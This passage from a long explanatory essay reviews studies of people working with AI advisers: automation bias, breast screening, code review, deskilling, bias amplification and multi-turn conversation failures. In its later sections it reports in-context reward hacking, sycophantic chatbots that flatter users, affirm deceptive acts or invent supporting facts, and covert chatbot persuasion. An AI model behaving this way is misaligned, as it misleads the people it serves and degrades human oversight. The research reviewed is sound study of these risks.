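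Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, which let the researchers measure their unaided accuracy. This accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so neither tiredness nor the mismatched pictures can easily explain the decline. Answering first did not protect this group, which scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The group also lost confidence in its unaided answers, despite no significant drop in their accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants mistakenly doubted themselves instead of the AI.

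The experiment's conditions were harsher than those of most real failures. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, and participants had no patient to examine or other information to check its advice against. But a real fault might be subtler and harder to notice. The result is good evidence that people can miss a severe failure, though it does not show how often they would miss one in a clinic.

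### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

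Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI did not make this rate substantially worse, which is what it was designed to test. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

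AI-supported screening therefore did better than radiologists without AI. The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether AI-supported screening also did better than the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that tested both. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (margin of error 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The radiologist may have added a little, but the margins of error overlap.

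Results from routine screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of about 463,000 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way. Sánchez points out that the Swedish trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

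These results are compatible with Dratsch's experiment, where the supposed AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. When a working system is rarely wrong, the benefit of its correct advice can outweigh severe harm in a few cases. Besides giving advice, the Swedish AI directed the radiologists' attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. This kind of division of labour did well in the 2026 meta-analysis.

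### Twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average developer's output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code), rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

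Human review became rarer over the same period, so human reviewers may not be the reason the quality stayed up. The share of changes that a person other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

The revert rate may have stayed stable because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, because the AI made fewer errors to begin with, or because human review never prevented many reverts. Reverts are also a coarse measure because, as He and colleagues note, they miss defects nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The study is good evidence that people working with AI can produce much more without a sudden drop in quality, but it provides little evidence of how much the human reviewers contributed.

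### GPT-4 and the doctors

Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

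Physicians with GPT-4 did no worse than those without it, but they gained almost nothing from it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than unaided physicians. This does not show that they wrongly rejected its answers, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 differently when they tested it alone. They entered a refined prompt with the full case and questions, whereas the physicians had no such prompt and asked whatever they liked. Goh and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain much of the gap. They also warn against using the result to argue for diagnosis without doctors, because clinicians had already collected and summarised the information in each case.

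GPT-4 was more useful for decisions about what to do next. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing patients than those with only conventional resources.

Newer models have widened the gap between AI and unaided physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another study of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These results mean that a doctor now has to add much more to improve on the AI, but both studies tested doctors working alone,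 so they do not show how well doctors would do with these systems.

### Would medical AI do better without correction?

According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argues that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, asking physicians to correct it is likely to make care worse. The first reason it gives is algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is that physicians who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to correct it.

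Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine to chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and computers alone were better than the best human-computer teams by 2017. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a healthcare AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

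The 2024 meta-analysis supports the central claim, since teams did clearly worse than the AI when the AI was the better partner. The 100 cases show why this can happen even to careful people. When almost all of the advice is right, rejecting a small share of the correct advice adds more errors than catching a large share of the wrong advice removes. But in nearly all of those experiments the person had the final say on a complete answer, so they are evidence against that arrangement, not against dividing the work as the Swedish radiologists did. In the GPT-4 trial, which supporters of the argument often cite, the physicians' task was not to correct a finished answer.

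The argument also depends on the AI being consistently better, and Schlicker's results give a rough idea of how consistent it must be. Participants scored about 9 points lower than the AI when it was working well and 58 points higher when it failed completely. On these figures, a person improves average accuracy only if the AI fails completely more than about 13% of the time, a rate no hospital would tolerate. If each error during a failure did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%.

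The case for removing the person is strong where the AI has a large, well-measured lead and its failures are rare or easy to detect by other means. It is much weaker where one failure could do great harm, or where nobody has tested the AI alone under real conditions. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they also make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. The ScreenTrustCAD result fits that exception.

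### Does oversight wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also think that human oversight works badly, but they want to repair it instead of removing it. They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own and ask the user to approve some. Users get so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose track of the process and, over time, lose the skill to judge it.

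This could get worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of the AI, because it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is still running. They answer the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by arguing that training on people's preferences works only if those preferences reflect careful judgement.

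Data on code review support part of this account. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. Comments on changes with no detectable AI use also fell, to 46% of the early-2024 level. AI-written code therefore does not fully explain the decline, although some of those changes may have involved undetected AI.

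At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem more likely to have run short of time than to have lost the ability to review. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than the others. If reviewers had stopped paying attention to AI-written code, they would have left fewer comments on it.

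These figures show that people now examine a smaller share of the work, which is enough to weaken oversight, but not that supervising an AI makes someone worse at the task. Schlicker's participants were as accurate unaided at the end of the session as at the beginning, but skills are unlikely to decay within 40 recordings. To test for a loss of skill, researchers would have to measure the same people's unaided performance before and after months of using an AI.

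## How does repeated use change the person?

Repeated use of an AI adviser can change a person's judgement, trust and skill. Judgement here means what the person thinks before seeing the advice, trust means how much weight they give it, and skill means how well they can do the task unaided.

A person who trusts an AI adviser more accepts more of its advice, whether right or wrong, and a person who has lost skill is less able to tell the difference. Of these changes, a shift in judgement is the hardest to notice, because someone who has absorbed the adviser's bias starts to agree with it. If an AI overvalues houses by 20% and an estate agent gradually learns to do the same, their estimates will match, and the agent will no longer see a disagreement that might prompt them to check.

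### Learning a bias from a machine

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people absorb an AI's bias in this way in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They began by showing 50 people 100 arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and asking whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy expression, so every array had a correct answer, and exactly half the arrays were more sad. Participants called 53% of the arrays more sad. Much of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when they called 57% more sad, so practice alone seems to have reduced it.

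The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. It classified 65% of them as more sad.

Finally, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the network disagreed.

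The most important result is that, before seeing the network's answer to each array, participants called 51% of arrays sad in the first of six blocks and 61% in the last. They could not have been copying that answer, so they must have learned the network's general tendency.

### Why the network exaggerated the bias

Training adjusts a network to match as many of its labels as possible. If the faces predict the labels well, the network does this best by learning to base its answers on the faces. Noisy labels are harder to predict from the faces, so the network matches more of them by favouring the more common label.

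Suppose, as an extreme case, that the labels have nothing to do with the faces, but 53% of the labels are "sad". A network that randomly answers "sad" 53% of the time matches about 50.2% of the labels (0.53² + 0.47²). A network that always answers "sad" matches 53%, so the best strategy is to turn a slight majority into a unanimous answer.

Glickman and Sharot used artificial labels to confirm that the network exaggerated the participants' bias because their answers were also inconsistent. When they took the correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", the network's bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels with the same excess of "sad", the network classified every array as sad. The participants' answers fell between these two cases. They were right 63% of the time and gave the network a bias of 15 points.

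### The same answers under another name

Glickman and Sharot also repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. These people studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. They called 55% of them sad, which was not significantly more than the first group did. A new group then saw these people's answers instead of the network's. The researchers told one further group that the network's answers came from a person, and another that people's answers came from an AI.

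| Source of the answers | Label | Own answer changed after a disagreement | Arrays called sad, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| Network | Person | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant change (average 51%) |

Labeling the adviser as an AI or a human had a large effect on whether people changed an answer in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, but almost none in Kahn's aircraft experiment. This may be because Kahn's human adviser was an analyst, while Glickman and Sharot's was another participant. People may trust an AI about as much as an expert, but more than someone no more experienced than they are.

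The bias that participants learned depended on both the answers they saw and how those answers were labelled. The network amplified the bias and participants adopted much of it, but no group ended up more biased than the answers it saw. People who saw answers from a network that called 65% of arrays sad came to call 61% sad themselves, and those who saw human answers labelled as AI reached about 55%, the same as their source.

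The bias grew from about 3 points in the first group to 11 in the last block of the third, so one pass round the loop would multiply it by about 3.7. But Glickman and Sharot never trained a second network on the third group's answers, so they tested the steps of the loop without completing it. The multiplier would have to fall as the bias neared its limit of 50 points, and it might be smaller from the start if the first network were trained on answers from people who had already practised.

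### Accurate advice and generated images

In a second experiment, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They did 30 trials with each of three simple algorithms. One was always right, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors as large as the biased algorithm's but in no consistent direction. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

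With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger and grew over time when new groups of 50 worked with only one algorithm for five blocks. The bias averaged 5 points, and the accurate algorithm reduced errors by 3.6 points. An accurate adviser that answers after every attempt works much like a teacher with an answer key, so the process that spreads a bias can also improve judgement.

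People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence of the two was about the same.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, each of a different race and gender combination, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group, which saw abstract patterns instead, went from 28% to 27%.

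The images influenced people's second set of choices, which they made soon after seeing the images. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A much longer experiment found far less change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

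Political views may be harder to change than judgments about faces, which could partly explain the contrast with the face experiment. People may have held a view on economic policy for years, but they have little reason to defend an answer about a dozen faces they saw for half a second. Resistance to change can't be the whole explanation, because a single conversation moved the political views by 21 points.

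The amount of exposure probably matters more. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the network's answer to the same question 300 times. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and presumably had to keep its arguments brief enough to go unnoticed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's advantage in open debate came from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

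Timing may also contribute, because persuasion fades. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for one side. After a month, about half the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. A small effect from scattered remarks could fade between remarks, whereas the face experiment measured people while they were still using the network.

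The political experiment shows that using a biased chatbot for weeks does not necessarily change people's views much. It did not test an adviser that gives an opinion on every case for months, as many medical systems do. A radiologist using such a system has as much exposure as the people judging faces, but can also weigh the advice against training and experience. Neither experiment tested that combination of exposure and expertise.

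### Trust when errors stay hidden

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that whether people come to trust a good adviser more and a bad one less depends on whether they learn the right answers. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The researchers used the fifth to measure how this record affected people's trust.

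When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, consistently helpful models persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, helpful models persuaded them 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, so people had not learned which models to trust. Trust tended to start high and fall when people saw evidence of errors, rather than build up as the model proved reliable.

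The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right when choosing between two options. People who know the subject should find it easier to spot a bad adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did this with human advisers, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were.

In one experiment, conversations with a language model were more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer. In another, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, but these results suggest that a model's explanations can make its advice more influential.

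Trust can also make errors harder to see. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and a user checks half of its answers and assumes the rest are right. The user finds about 5 errors. If the user is satisfied with this and checks only a tenth of the next 100 answers, they find about 1 error. The AI seems to have improved even though its error rate is the same, which encourages the user to check even less.

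*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments with a similar pattern, in which systems that gave direct answers led to more reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The essay does not give the size of these effects. These results are consistent with Schlicker's experiment, in which most participants failed to notice that an AI had stopped working, although that study did not compare forms of advice.

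### Do doctors lose skill?

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system for it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. The standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

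Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it in only some colonoscopies, as Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI.

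The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, at almost the same rate as before. They found cancer in 6 patients before the change and 8 after it. The measured decline was in adenomas overall rather than in the most serious findings, but these numbers are too small to show that patients were safe.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The clinics may also have changed their routines. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find.

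The patients differed too. For example, the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection slightly because doctors in the study were more likely to find adenomas in men. Detection fell instead, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. To rule out the other explanations, they would have needed data from similar clinics without AI over the same months.

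Even if the AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou describes another study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth might keep looking less widely when it is off, but might recover quickly once the AI is removed.

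*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
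| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI use differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. However, the margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors included a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the trial could have missed lasting deskilling.

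A Japanese study weakens the idea that unaided detection falls whenever doctors also use AI. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre where half the rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Improvement for other reasons over the three years might have hidden a small loss from using AI.

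AI might help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to examine the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully. But with only three doctors in each group, the difference could reflect the individual doctors rather than their training.

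The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure doctors' unaided work, but not strong evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling. The effect probably also depends on whether people keep practising. A doctor using AI in a colonoscopy still moves the camera and examines the bowel, while someone who asks a chatbot for an answer may skip the task entirely.

### Help now and ability later

A four-week MIT experiment with 67 participants measured both a chatbot's immediate help and people's later ability to judge whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. Using the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, according to the MIT Media Lab. But in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, Mansoor reports the study as evidence that relying too much on chatbots can weaken people's own ability to recognise misinformation. A company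 that measured only accuracy with the chatbot would miss any such loss.

Loss of skill can also lead to more reliance. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described using AI to write code that they then did not understand well enough to fix. They asked the AI to correct the errors, but its changes often caused new ones and left them with even more code they did not understand. One participant tried to check an answer by asking a second model, which "kept giving similar answers". These interviews show how reliance can reinforce itself, but not how common this is.

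## What happens when a user acts on advice and returns with a new situation?

The engineering students who asked an AI to repair code it had written were in a return loop. They acted on its advice and came back with a situation that the advice had helped create. In such a loop, an early mistake can affect all the later advice, but the results of following that advice can also expose the mistake.

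### One consultation, step by step

A baker who sells 200 loaves a week at £4 each might tell a chatbot that sales have fallen since a supermarket opened nearby, and ask what to do.

| Step | What happens | What could have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The model suggests cutting the price to £3.50 | The model suggests opening earlier |
| Action | She cuts the price | She cuts it only on older loaves |
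| Outcome | She sells 210 loaves | The supermarket cuts its own price, and she sells 190 |
| Report | She writes that the cut worked and sales are up | She adds that revenue fell from £800 to £735 |
| New advice | The model suggests cutting the price of cakes too | The model suggests going back to £4 |

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give the baker different suggestions for the same question. When she acts on one, the result depends partly on things that neither she nor the model controls. She then decides what to report, and the model cannot take account of anything she leaves out.

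When the user returns, the model receives the whole conversation, including its own first suggestion. It never had evidence that price was the problem, but the conversation now contains a price cut and her report that the cut worked, and the next reply is likely to build on both. Her report can't establish that the cut worked, because nobody can know how many loaves she would have sold that week at £4.

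If the model's suggestion, the result of acting on it and the baker's report can each take two forms, one round has 8 possible paths and three rounds have 512. Different paths can still end in the same place. For example, if the baker checks her accounts every month, she may return to £4 whichever suggestion she got first. Whether two conversations end in the same place depends on whether the difference between them shrinks or grows with each round.

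### A task that arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with the same starting point can differ. They split the complete instructions for each of 600 tasks, such as writing a short program or solving a word problem, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one task, the simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and in later messages gave the number of snowballs he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted.

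The researchers ran each task ten times on each of 15 models. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once. Models that got all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording does not explain the drop. In a smaller test with two of the models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem. Models often answered before they had the information they needed, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on those early answers.

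A model's average score can fall because its best work gets worse or because its results vary more. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction at once, but in only five when the instruction arrives in pieces. Its average halves, but its best runs are as good as before. Laban and colleagues measured ability by a model's 90th-percentile score across runs, and unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When instructions arrived in pieces, ability fell by 16%, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. They concluded that the models had mainly become less reliable.

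However, these measures make the loss of ability look small. Four of the six kinds of task were pass or fail. If a model solves such a task in only 2 of 10 runs, its 90th-percentile score is still 100, so a fall from ten successes to two counts entirely as unreliability. The result shows that the models could still solve many of the problems, but not that they were likely to do so.

A further test suggests that conversation amplifies small differences. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's best and worst runs differed by only 2.8 points when it received the full instruction at once. When the instruction arrived in pieces, the gap was still around 30 points, even with the simulated user also set to the lowest temperature. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a slightly different early reply can lead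 to a very different final answer.

The true loss may be larger than 39%. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), points out that each conversation is scored by its best answer, so a model gets several attempts when the instruction arrives in pieces but only one when it arrives whole. The simulated user never acts on an answer or brings back a result, so the experiment covers the model's part of the baker's loop but not what happens when the baker acts on the advice.

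### How newer models do

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, down from 39% for earlier models. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

Other researchers have found losses of different sizes. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the four pass-or-fail tasks. Its score fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and the gap between its best and worst results in five runs averaged 53 points. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o. That test ran each conversation only once, so it does not show how much the results vary between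 runs.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models that could look up documents. Splitting a question across several messages lowered average answer quality by 11.7% and widened the spread between runs by 47%, while the best runs hardly changed. Because answers could earn partial credit, this is better evidence that the models kept their ability than a pass-or-fail test would provide.

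In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' follow-up questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may come from follow-up questions being harder rather than from the conversation itself.

Liu and colleagues disagree with Laban's team about the cause. They argue that a model given an incomplete message sensibly guesses what a typical user would want, and that the simulated user then fails to correct a wrong guess. In support, they added a second model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request before passing it on, which raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%. But this also removes the model's earlier replies, so the improvement could come from clearer requests, the missing replies or both.

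### Do a model's old replies mislead it?

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the model's earlier replies separately. They took finished conversations, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. In a smaller sample, filler as long as the original replies had almost the same effect, so the shorter conversation does not explain the improvement.

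The average change is small because large changes in both directions partly cancel out. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these answers might have changed in any rerun, since the models do not always give the same output. Scores rose by 22 points when the model had to write commands for other software but fell by 13 points when it had to write a program, perhaps because its earlier replies contained useful code.

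Deleting all of a model's earlier advice would therefore be a poor remedy. According to The Decoder, Laban's team recommends that when a conversation goes wrong, the user should ask the model to summarise all the requests so far, then start a new conversation from that summary. The baker could then keep the facts about her shop and drop the assumption that her price was too high, as long as the summary didn't repeat it.

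### Chasing the reported result

Bringing results back to the model can create a different problem, which Pan and colleagues named "in-context reward hacking" in 2024. Reward hacking means scoring well on a target in a way that defeats its purpose, and it is "in-context" when it happens through the text the model receives, without retraining. A model that receives the results of its outputs optimizes further for its target and causes side effects.

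Suppose the baker asks the chatbot to help her sell as many loaves as possible and reports only that number each week. She sells 200 loaves at £4, 210 at £3.50 and 220 at £3. Each report makes another price cut look like a good idea, but her weekly revenue falls from £800 to £735 and then to £660. Her reports are accurate, and the chatbot increases sales, as she asked. Stopping after one cut would have cost her £65 a week, but the second cut raises that to £140.

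### Advice that agrees with the user

The baker's opinions affect the advice too. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. If she says she thinks her price is too high, a sycophantic model agrees. She then comes back more confident and states her view more firmly, and the model agrees again.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) that compared 11 models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions were deceptive or illegal. Sycophantic replies made users less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but users preferred these replies and trusted them more. People therefore have a reason to return to the adviser that distorts their judgement, and its developer has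 little commercial reason to change it.

Testing only a model's first reply can miss much of this. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fifth and sixth out of 16 on opening replies. When the models continued real conversations, they ranked 11th and 14th, mainly because they used flattery and humanlike speech far more often. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth on opening replies and fifth in longer conversations.

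### Could a rational user spiral into a false belief?

Some people have come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, and one project has documented almost 300 such cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could lead even a perfectly rational person to such beliefs.

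In their model, the user wants to know whether a claim is true and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, usually the one she currently favours. The chatbot then finds two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to make something up. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence.

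Each fact multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in the direction it points. To become 99% sure of the wrong answer, she must reach odds of 99 to 1, which takes at least 12 more misleading facts than correct ones, because 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, it happened in half of the simulated conversations. Such a chatbot gives her no information about the world, so she ends up certain of whichever side her first few opinions happened to favour.

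Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the danger but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to report. When the user states the wrong opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the right one, both facts point the wrong way only 16% of the time (0.4²). If p is her confidence in the wrong answer, a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot gives her a misleading fact with this probability:

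0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This is more than one half when p is above about 71%, and the facts then tend to lead her further from the truth. At lower values of p, they tend to lead her back to it. Pagan's simulated recommender had a similar threshold, and users on opposite sides of it drifted apart.

Warning the user also helped, but again only partly. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies, became certain of the wrong answer much less often. When the chatbot could invent facts, moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to this user than constant sycophancy, which was easy to detect.

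The most questionable assumption is that the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence. Suppose she also learns one fact per round from elsewhere, as reliable as those the chatbot finds. With the truthful but always sycophantic chatbot, the dividing line rises from 71% to about 92%. With two outside facts per round, it disappears, and the evidence always tends to lead her back. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50 to 70% of the time. At 50%, one outside fact per round is enough. A chatbot that always invents supporting facts is much harder to counter, since a nearly certain user would need more than five outside facts per round.

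This assumption can also become more accurate as a spiral continues. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and, on a chatbot's advice, cut ties with his family, who might have told him otherwise.

Chandra and colleagues also treat their ideal reasoner as the most resistant user possible, which is doubtful. The basic version of that user wrongly trusts the chatbot to be impartial, and a stubborn person who gives its replies little weight would change her mind more slowly. Many people would also lose interest long before the hundredth round. The model shows that sycophancy can be enough to mislead an isolated user, but it does not estimate how many real users are misled this way.

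### When results correct the advice

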